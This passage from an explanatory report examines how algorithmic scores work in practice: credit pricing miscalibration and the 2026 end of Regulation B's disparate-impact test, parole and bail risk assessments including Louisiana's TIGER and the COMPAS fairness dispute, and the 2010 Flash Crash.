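Black borrowers and men paid relatively low interest rates for their level of risk. Women paid almost the same rate as men but defaulted less often. Black borrowers paid slightly less than Hispanic borrowers but defaulted more often.

#### How a wrong score produces unequal returns

A simplified example shows how errors in a score could lead to such a gap. A lender gives two equally large groups an 8% risk of default, but the true rates are 10% and 6%. It makes one-year loans at 14.1%, which would earn 5% if the score were right, and it loses the whole principal when a borrower defaults. Its returns are

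- 0.90 × 1.1413 − 1 = 2.7% on the group with 10% defaults;
- 0.94 × 1.1413 − 1 = 7.3% on the group with 6% defaults.

Accurate pricing would have meant interest rates of 16.7% for the riskier group and 11.7% for the safer one, so the safer group is in effect paying for the riskier one. The problem doesn't show up in the lender's accounts, because 8% of all its borrowers default, as predicted, and its overall return is 5%, as planned.

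Coots and colleagues found evidence of this kind of miscalibration. They trained their own model on the platform's variables, without race or gender, as a stand-in for the hidden score. This model substantially underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's interest rates showed the same pattern. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

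The researchers also considered other explanations for the gaps. One was that the platform demanded a higher return on riskier loans. It did, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so this policy should have made their loans more profitable. Another was that these groups shopped around more and accepted only the best offers. To test this, the researchers used 125,345 later applications to estimate what the platform would have earned if everyone it approved had taken the first loan they asked for. The gaps remained, but this test is less conclusive because only about 15% of approved applicants took a loan, and the researchers had to estimate the returns on the rest from those who did.

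#### A remedy that the law forbids

Adding race and gender to the model corrected the miscalibration. Coots and colleagues estimate that if a lender used this model, approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men. They would rise by about 1 point for applicants from the other racial groups and 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. But US law prohibits lenders from basing a decision on race or gender, even to make it more accurate.

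The two models barely differ in overall accuracy. A standard measure is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a borrower who defaulted than to one who repaid. This was 66.5% for the model without race and gender and 66.7% for the model with them. A developer who checked only this number before release would have had no reason to suspect a problem with either group.

It is unclear which model is fairer. A model that ignores race and gender formally treats applicants alike, but it charges women more than their risk warrants. Including them would match prices to risk, but at the expense of Black borrowers, whom fair lending law was partly meant to protect. A lender could instead look for permitted variables that explain the remaining differences in risk. Nobody knows what those are, though Coots and colleagues mention one candidate, whether a borrower has friends or relatives who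 can help in a bad month.

The audit covers only pricing, not approval, again because of selective labels. A lender could refuse half of all Black applicants at random, price the remaining loans accurately and still pass the profit test. The platform also had to infer race and gender from names and other clues, which may have made the gaps look smaller than they are. The audit examines only one lender, although Coots and colleagues cite other research that also found consumer credit scores underestimated the risk of Black borrowers.

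### When a score changes the borrower

A higher interest rate can itself cause defaults, which makes credit scoring another case of performative prediction. The examples so far have left out this effect by treating a borrower's risk as fixed.

Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2020, distinguish stable models from optimal ones. D(θ) is the population that results from using model θ, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on borrower z.

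- A model θ* is stable if it minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over borrowers drawn from D(θ*). Given the population that θ* has produced, no other model would fit better.
- A model is optimal if it minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over borrowers drawn from D(θ). Here each candidate is judged on the population that it would itself produce.

Suppose that among similar borrowers the default rate is 6% plus 0.4 times the predicted rate, because the lender charges more when it expects more defaults. If the lender predicts 6%, 8.4% will default. The lender then retrains its model on these records and predicts 8.4%, and 9.4% default. Each round closes 60% of the remaining distance to 10%. The predictions settle at 10%, because a prediction of 10% leads to a default rate of 10%. With a multiplier above 1, they would have kept climbing.

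The stable model doesn't have the lowest possible error. If a default counts as 1, a repayment counts as 0, and error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the stable model's average error is 0.09. A model that predicted no defaults would lead to the lowest interest rate and a default rate of 6%, for an average error of 0.06. No other prediction gives a lower error. This second model underestimates the default rate, but its error is lower than the stable model's because fewer people default.

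No lender would want to use that model, because the lender would charge 5% interest and lose about 1.3% on its loans. "Optimal" means only that a model does best on the chosen measure of error. A lender that measured profit, or a regulator that counted households in default, would choose a different model.

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, yet four of every ten defaults under it would not have happened at the lowest interest rate. The lender could discover this only by offering similar borrowers different rates, preferably at random, and comparing how many default. The 0.4 in the example is invented, and its real value probably varies a lot between types of loan.

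### Borrowers who adapt to the score

Borrowers can also change their behaviour on purpose. Where few people have a credit history, lenders may use mobile phone records instead, and phone use is easier to change than income. In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues paid participants according to how an algorithm classified their phone use, and participants changed how they used their phones to earn more. Algorithms that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change performed better than standard ones.

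Borrowers can game any credit score that relies on a habit that is correlated with repayment but doesn't cause it. If people who make many phone calls tend to repay, a lender may offer frequent callers bigger loans. Once borrowers find out, those who were unlikely to repay can make more calls too, and call frequency becomes a weaker predictor of repayment. A test on data from before the score came into use would therefore overstate how well it works.

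Digital lending is already common in Kenya, where 32% of adults borrow from mobile-money providers. Annualised interest rates can exceed 100%, and borrowers have accused some lenders of publicly shaming them to collect debts. According to research that Mwesigwa and colleagues cite, some borrowers respond by switching to a new SIM card or by repaying one digital loan with another. Default rates on digital loans have reached 40%. It is hard to know how much these tactics contribute, since interest rates that high would cause many defaults anyway.

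Lenders have reacted by collecting more data and relying more on scores. Mwesigwa and colleagues spent nine months of 2025 studying this work at startups, banks and telephone companies in Nairobi. Staff used technical and legal workarounds to obtain data, interpreted risk in several ways and negotiated over whether a model performed well enough. The researchers conclude that lenders not only fit their models to the world but also change the world to suit them. Borrowers respond to lenders by changing SIM cards, and lenders respond by demanding more data, so both the scores and the behaviour they measure keep changing.

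### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

Until 2026, American lenders had a legal reason to look for unintended disparities in every kind of loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and broadened in 1976, prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised disparate impact. A neutral practice that burdened a protected group could be illegal even if nobody intended the disparity. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice would have met that need just as well.

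The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026, 91 Fed. Reg. 21620). Regulation B now specifies that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not include this test. Lenders still may not discriminate on purpose, including by using a neutral criterion as a deliberate stand-in for race.

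Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims over some loans. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and some state laws cover other credit, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans like those Coots and colleagues audited, especially in states without strong laws of their own.

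#### The arguments over the rule

The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which bans acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA simply prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the CFPB reads this as a ban on intentional discrimination. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the 1977 regulation, had relied on committee reports rather than the Act's wording.

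Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in 1971, when it first recognised disparate impact in employment. A 1976 Senate report cited that case and said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Congress also declined to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, but its conservative majority may well side with the CFPB, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor.

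The CFPB worries that lenders afraid of disparate-impact claims will consider race in designing their policies, or will avoid innovations whose effects they cannot predict. Opponents of its position object that the agency gave no examples of lenders considering race for this reason. They also argue that intent is very hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them hostile, and answered that "policy cannot override the law".

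The audit by Coots and colleagues gives the CFPB's worry some support, because the fix they tested did use race and gender. But a lender can also train several models without race, measure the disparities each one produces and choose the least unequal of those that predict about equally well. The chosen model does not use applicants' race, so the disagreement is over whether choosing it this way is unacceptably race-conscious. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) maintains that such analyses do not lead lenders to treat similar individuals differently.

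The Alliance filed that complaint against the CFPB in a federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026, with another non-profit and two companies that test lenders' models. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the two sides have until 12 January 2027 to finish filing their arguments. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

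#### Will lenders still look for disparities?

Supporters of the rule told the CFPB that lenders have a commercial reason to find and remove unnecessary barriers because they already want to lend to every creditworthy customer. This is partly true, but the lender in the worked example hit its target return while overcharging one group and undercharging the other. It would have found the error only by comparing the groups. A competitor could win over the safer group with cheaper loans, but only if it could identify those borrowers without using the characteristic that distinguishes them.

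Some early evidence suggests that lenders are testing less. The two companies in the Washington case, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders detect disparities and find alternatives. Both allege that clients have cut spending on these services because of the rule. SolasAI adds that other customers paused contract talks and that it had to delay raising money from investors. Although the companies have an interest in the outcome and the complaint doesn't quantify the lost work, they are well placed to notice a fall in demand.

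However, one anonymous commenter told the CFPB that they expected little change in banks' compliance programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims. Several lenders' representatives asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could go on estimating applicants' race to check their own results. Lenders that offer mortgages, or that operate in states with strict laws, will probably keep the staff and software for such checks, but a company that makes only personal loans in other states has less reason to.

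State laws may not remain a reliable substitute. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers home lending and, according to state officials, automated decisions about loans. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. It also objects that its members must now pay to check whether their underwriting, pricing and servicing produce uneven results across protected groups.

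## Parole: how officials respond to a risk score

Parole is release before the end of a prison sentence, under supervision and on conditions such as a curfew. If a sentence is four to eight years, for example, a parole board decides when in that period to release the prisoner. American boards have used risk assessments since the 1920s. A modern assessment estimates a prisoner's chance of re-arrest from age, criminal record and other facts. A rule then converts the estimate into a label, such as "low risk", or a recommendation, which the board considers alongside the rest of the file when it makes its decision.

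A more accurate score improves only the prediction, and its effect on re-arrests depends on how the parole board uses it. Suppose 1,000 prisoners apply for parole, half with a 20% chance of re-arrest and half with a 50% chance. The board cannot tell which prisoners are in which half, so it releases 300 from each, and police later re-arrest 210 of the 600. Then the board gets a score that separates the two halves perfectly. If it uses the score to release the 600 safest prisoners, re-arrests fall to 150. If it releases the same people as before, re-arrests stay at 210. If it uses the score only to refuse parole to 200 of the riskier prisoners it would have released, re-arrests fall to 110, but 200 more people stay in prison.

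### Pennsylvania: forecasts that overlapped with the file

Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of parole in 2008, after two parolees shot and killed two police officers. The parole board later began to receive machine learning forecasts. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluates these forecasts, which Berk helped to develop. The model predicted whether each prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for a non-violent crime, or not arrested. The board also saw a reliability rating, which measured how consistently the algorithm made that prediction despite its built-in randomness.

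In the second half of 2012, some forecasts didn't arrive in time for the hearing, mostly because of data delays, which created something close to a random experiment. Among prisoners at their first parole hearing, the board released 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one. Even this small difference may overstate the effect. Staff prioritized forecasts for violent offenders, who made up 54% of the prisoners with forecasts and 34% of those without, and the board paroled violent offenders about ten percentage points less often anyway. That imbalance could account for about two of the four points.

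The board was more likely to parole people with safer forecasts even when it had not seen those forecasts. Among non-violent offenders whose high-reliability forecasts arrived too late, it paroled 70% of those with a prediction of no arrest and 54% of those with a prediction of violent arrest. When the forecasts arrived on time, the figures were 73% and 39%, so some predictions of violent arrest may have influenced the board. But among violent offenders with that prediction, the board paroled about the same share whether the forecast was late (40%) or on time (41%). Berk concludes that the overall pattern hardly changed, partly because the forecasts and the board's older tools used much the same information.

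Individual decisions may have changed more. Berk trained a second model on the decisions the board made with forecasts, then used it to predict what the board would have decided in the other cases if it had seen forecasts. The model predicted that the board would have refused 17% of the people it had paroled and paroled 48% of those it had refused. Berk warns against taking these numbers literally. They imply a parole rate of about 70%, but the board paroled only 58% of the people whose forecasts it saw.

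Re-arrests fell after the forecasts became routine. Berk compared people paroled before and after the change, allowing for a gradual trend over time, and found that the odds of a violent arrest under supervision, relative to no arrest, fell by 34%, and the odds of a non-violent arrest by 19%. This means the share of parolees arrested fell from about 35% to about 30%. Berk had projected that re-arrests would drop by about half if the board relied on the forecasts alone, and estimates that it achieved roughly half of that reduction. But a fall from 35% to 30% is closer to a quarter of the projected reduction.

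It is also unclear whether the forecasts caused the fall, given how little they seemed to change decisions in 2012. Board members may have used them more later. The discussions that accompanied the forecasts may also have led members to look more closely at non-violent prisoners. Berk knew of no other change at the time that could explain the result, but parole practices change often and the study's design cannot rule one out.

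### New York: a board with other goals

In 2011 New York's legislature told its parole board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, because the board tended to dwell on the original crime. The board adopted COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) built a separate model to evaluate the board's decisions. They trained it on data about 4,168 men paroled between 2012 and 2015, using 91 variables.

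The board released only about 20% of applicants, but it did not choose them mainly for their low risk. About 31% of those it released were arrested within three years. The model predicts that the rate would have been 35% if the board had released everyone. Laqueur and Copus estimate that the board could have released 80% of applicants in 2015 with the same arrest rates, both overall and for violent felonies, by choosing the lowest-risk prisoners. The number of arrests would still have risen, because four times as many people would have been released.

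This estimate depends on predictions for people the board refused, which raises the problem of selective labels. Laqueur and Copus could check some of the predictions, because 6,784 of these prisoners later left prison when their sentences expired. The model predicted that 9% of them would be arrested for a violent felony within three years, and 11.7% were. Even if everyone the board refused was twice as risky as the model predicted, the board could have released 49%.

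COMPAS was supposed to make New York's parole board pay more attention to risk. But the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy group, read 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in refusal and found that most of the prisoners had low COMPAS scores. The board may have wanted to punish serious crimes for longer, or feared a scandal if a released murderer killed again. Among the men it paroled, only about 1% of those convicted of second-degree murder were arrested for another violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. New York law lets the board consider more than risk, so some of its refusals of low-risk prisoners may reflect a different goal rather than a bad prediction, and a better score would not change those refusals.

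### Louisiana: a score that can prevent a hearing

Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed a score called TIGER about a decade ago with a $1.75 million federal grant. It was meant to identify which prisoners needed services such as addiction counselling or job training. The score became part of the parole process in 2018, and at first it could work in a prisoner's favour. According to LSU, a low score helped Theortric Givens win release after 44 years.

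Under Louisiana's old law, a prisoner needed a low-risk rating to get parole by majority vote, but a unanimous panel could release someone without one. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) has required both a low-risk rating and a unanimous vote since 1 August 2024. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in April 2025 that Louisiana was the only state to use risk scores to exclude large numbers of prisoners automatically. About 13,000 people, nearly half the prison population, had moderate or high ratings, although not all were otherwise eligible for parole. By mid-December 2024, the board had cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score. One of these was for Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and whose TIGER score put him at moderate risk.

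TIGER relies mostly on facts that a prisoner cannot change, such as age at first arrest, past employment and earlier parole violations. It does not count classes or good conduct in prison. This matters less when the score is used to assign counselling, because a mistake may only send someone to an unnecessary course. When the score decides who may apply for parole, a mistake can add years to someone's time in prison. If 40 of every 100 people with a given rating would reoffend, excluding all 100 also keeps 60 people in prison who would not have reoffended.

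The law requires the board to act on an unfavorable score, but a single vote can still deny parole to a prisoner with a low score. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica that its purpose was to keep people from returning to prison. Its creators did not intend it to keep people in prison, but legislators deliberately used it that way. Several legal scholars say the law may also violate the constitutional ban on retroactively increasing a sentence.

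The board paroled 185 prisoners in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the previous two, according to a later ProPublica analysis. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from about half to about a quarter. If that share had not changed, the board would have paroled about 343 people, so roughly three quarters of the decline came from holding fewer hearings.

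It is unknown how much of this was due to the score. The same law also required prisoners to go three years without a serious disciplinary offence, up from one. The board's director, Francis Abbott, adds that a 2017 reform had already released many of the people with simpler cases. Webster and Maldonado (2026) report in *Louisiana’s tough-on-crime policies stand to cost public millions more for years* that the number of state prisoners has risen by about 8% since Landry took office. However, the state has also limited time off for good behaviour. TIGER's influence on parole will probably decline eventually, because Louisiana has abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed their crime on or after 1 August 2024.

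### Bail and sentencing: where most of the evidence comes from

Most evidence on how officials use risk scores comes from bail and sentencing rather than parole. Bail decisions determine whether people wait for trial at home or in jail, and on what terms. They are useful to researchers because courts make many of them, judges with different habits handle similar cases, and the outcome is usually known within months. The findings may not fully apply to parole boards, which consider people who have already served years in prison.

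*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known estimate of what a risk score could achieve. The researchers trained a model on hundreds of thousands of New York City cases to predict which defendants would miss a court date. In their simulation, using the model to decide whom to jail reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the model rated in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

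To deal with selective labels, the researchers used the differences between judges. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. They knew how all of these defendants had behaved, so they could compare the model's choices with the stricter judges' results. This method works less well for parole. Laqueur and Copus point out that if the most lenient board member releases 40% of applicants, it provides no direct evidence about the other 60%.

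#### What happened when courts adopted scores

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that 90% of defendants would have received such a release immediately if judges had followed the recommendations, but only 29% did. The law slightly increased the number of people released before trial, but the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

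Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s to divert the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Doleac, found that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, but it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

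Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raised a defendant's score in Virginia, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency and continued to do so. They were deliberately disregarding one of the score's best predictors. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation would count this kind of leniency as an error, which suggests that such simulations overstate how badly judges predict.

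*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment gives each defendant three scores, for the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The scores use nine factors, including age and previous convictions but not race or gender. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the assessment. Judges could accept, modify or ignore its recommendation.

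The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved. Weak evidence suggested that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the result may not apply to other judges, because this analysis covered only one. The same judge also decided cases with and without the assessment, so anything the judge learned from one set could have influenced the other and hidden part of the effect.

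#### Why the simulated gains shrank

In a simulation, a rule replaces the judge, but in a real court the score is just one more piece of information for the judge to consider. It can change a decision only if it adds something new and the judge believes it and shares the goal behind it. Pennsylvania's forecasts largely repeated what was already in the file, New York's board seems to have cared about more than risk, and Kentucky's judges often disagreed with the recommended default. The scores in use were also simpler than the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, so even if officials had always followed them, the predicted gains might not have appeared.

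A judge's decision may also not change what happens to the defendant. In Dane County, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return. A defendant with enough money can pay cash bail and leave, while one given a signature bond may stay in jail because of another case. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses data from a later randomised trial in Utah, also distinguishes a judge's decision to release a defendant from what the defendant experiences.

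### Overrides and undue reliance

An override can correct a score or introduce a new bias. Suppose a score recommends releasing 100 Black and 100 White defendants with the same estimated risk, and a judge overrides it for 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the White ones. An audit of the score alone would find nothing wrong, although the judge's decisions are unequal.

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found this pattern in Kentucky. When the default was release without cash bail, judges were more likely to override it for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar White defendants. Judges in counties with more White residents also followed the new default more often, which widened the statewide racial gap in initial bail decisions. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends. The two findings are compatible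 because Albright studied the first bail decision and Stevenson studied who ended up in jail.

Overrides are often worse than the recommendations they replace. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so some judges evidently had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Banning overrides would also prevent these better decisions.

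Undue reliance is the opposite mistake, in which an official follows a score despite good reasons not to. In Dane County, when the assessment's recommendation differed from the judge's decision, the recommendation tended to be harsher. In 20.7% of cases, the assessment recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Imai and colleagues estimated that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following them automatically would generally have made the decisions worse.

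Some Louisiana parole board members denied parole to everyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it. Others asked whether the score was right. Alonzo Allen had a moderate rating when he applied in 2021, but the warden praised his efforts to overcome addiction, and the panel voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, Allen was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. One success does not prove that such overrides usually work, and Louisiana can no longer find out whether they do because people with Allen's rating do not get a hearing.

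### The COMPAS dispute

A score can also treat groups unequally before any official responds to it. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they were arrested again within two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk. The journalists concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

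Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a rating meant about the same thing for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were arrested again. An official who saw the rating would therefore have had little reason to interpret it differently by race.

Both sides were right about the numbers. They had chosen different measures of fairness, and these measures conflict whenever two groups have different rates of re-arrest. Chouldechova (2017) showed this with a formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

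FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that police arrest again.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who are arrested again. This was Northpointe's measure.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people arrested again whom the score had rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people not arrested again whom the score had rated high risk. ProPublica emphasised this measure.

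The formula follows from counting people. Suppose two groups of 600 have base rates of 50% and 40%, and a score has a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35 in both. In the first group, 300 people are arrested again, and 65% of them, or 195, were rated high risk. These 195 must be 60% of everyone rated high risk, so another 130 people were rated high risk but are not arrested again. They are about 43% of the 300 people who are not arrested again. In the second group, 156 people are correctly rated high risk, and 104 of the 360 who are not arrested again, or about 29%, are wrongly rated high risk.

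The 14-percentage-point gap arises even though the score is equally reliable in both groups by the other two measures. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 29% without missing more of the people who are re-arrested would require a PPV of about 69% in that group. A high-risk rating would then mean a 69% chance of re-arrest in one group and a 60% chance in the other. Only equal base rates or perfect predictions would avoid this conflict. The formula also applies to a parole board that sorts people by intuition, so abandoning scores would not remove the problem.

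Which measure matters more depends on how officials use the rating. False positives do more harm when a high rating can keep someone in prison, as in Louisiana, than when it leads to an offer of job training.

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) raised the more basic objection that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Participants recruited online read short descriptions of Broward County defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend. The majority answer was right for 67% of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A model that used only age and the number of previous convictions also reached 67%.

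This comparison may overstate how well people predict recidivism, because participants learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment without this feedback, and people did worse than the algorithm. Still, the success of the two-variable model suggests that courts may gain little accuracy from buying a complicated score.

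All these comparisons count arrests rather than crimes. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The re-arrest rates will be 40% and 30%, and a score that accurately predicts re-arrest will rate the first group as riskier. This could easily happen with drug offences, where arrests depend heavily on where police patrol. Partly for this reason, Laqueur and Copus looked separately at violent felonies, citing surveys of crime victims which suggest that racial gaps in arrests for violence mostly reflect differences in offending. However, arrests for violent felonies are harder to predict. When comparing a person who was later arrested with one who was not, their model gave the first person the higher risk score 79% of the time for arrests of any kind, but only 72% for violent felonies.

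## Trading: algorithms reacting to one another

Algorithmic trading uses software to decide what to buy and sell, when, and at what price. Some programs split an investor's large order into small pieces so that it moves the price less. Others buy and sell thousands of times a day for high-frequency traders, who rarely hold much for long. One program's orders can become another's input within milliseconds, whereas a risk score affects people only when somebody acts on it. Because trading programs react to one another, a market can collapse even if every program in it does what its owner intended.

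The best-documented example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no fresh news to explain either move. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading.

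### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000. Traders post orders to buy or sell at stated prices, and a market is liquid if enough of these orders are waiting that a large trade doesn't move the price much. The table gives the main events in Eastern time.

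| Time (p.m.) | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | Worry about European debt has already pushed share prices down. Buy orders total $2.65 billion, compared with nearly $6 billion that morning. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up a holding of about 3,300. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts. The price falls 3% in four minutes. |
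| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, passing many back and forth, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
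| 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to where it was before the drop. |

The seller was Waddell & Reed, which wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. It set its program to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The program sold all 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, in about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

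The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between related markets. They bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. At about 2:45, many firms' share-trading systems paused automatically so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Some firms then withdrew from the market. Investors who had asked to sell at any price found only stub quotes, placeholder offers that dealers posted far from the real price because the rules required them to quote a price. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

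The E-mini was already recovering while this happened. Pausing automatically protected each firm from trading on bad data, but so many firms paused at once that few buyers were left for anyone else.

### How selling in proportion to volume can feed on itself

Suppose other people trade 10,000 E-minis a minute and a program sells 9% of the previous minute's total volume. It starts by selling 900. If each contract it sells changes hands h times within the minute, counting the program's own sale, total volume rises by 900h, so the program sells more in the next minute. Its sales S in minute t + 1 are

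S(t + 1) = 0.09 × (10,000 + h × S(t)).

If the buyers keep what they buy, h is 1 and sales level off at 989 contracts a minute. If h is 5, sales rise from 900 to 1,305, then 1,487, and eventually level off at 1,636. If h is 10, they level off at 9,000. If h is above about 11, sales keep growing until the program runs out of contracts to sell. Resales add volume but no buyers who want to hold the contracts, so the program sells faster even though the market can absorb no more than before.

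The CFTC and SEC staff concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity in a volatile market. Waddell & Reed's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it, while the price was rising. Fast selling evidently did much less damage once buyers had returned.

### The dispute over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied that its trades had been disruptive, pointing out that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the fall and that the price had risen during part of its sale (FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*). Investors who, like Waddell & Reed, were selling to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, so its program accounted for less than half of that. Similar investors bought only about 50,000. The program was large enough to explain the whole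 30,000-contract shortfall, but removing any other 30,000 contracts of selling would also have eliminated it. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had also contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one does not intend to execute. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea does not establish that it caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini order displayed near the market price that day. They found many sell orders waiting well above the current price, which fits the allegation, but these orders had little or no relationship to later price changes. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and find the CFTC and SEC's explanation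 consistent with the data.

#### High-frequency traders

One study concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, though many people blamed them. Slides on an early version of the study include a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of American retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a main contributor to that day's volatility.

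The final version, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), makes a narrower claim. The researchers had records of all 15,000 or so accounts that traded the E-mini between 3 and 6 May. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because these accounts traded constantly but never built up large positions. The 16 accounts tended to buy in the seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, both on the three days before the crash and during it. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Slower dealers did change their behaviour, and kept what they had bought until after the pause.

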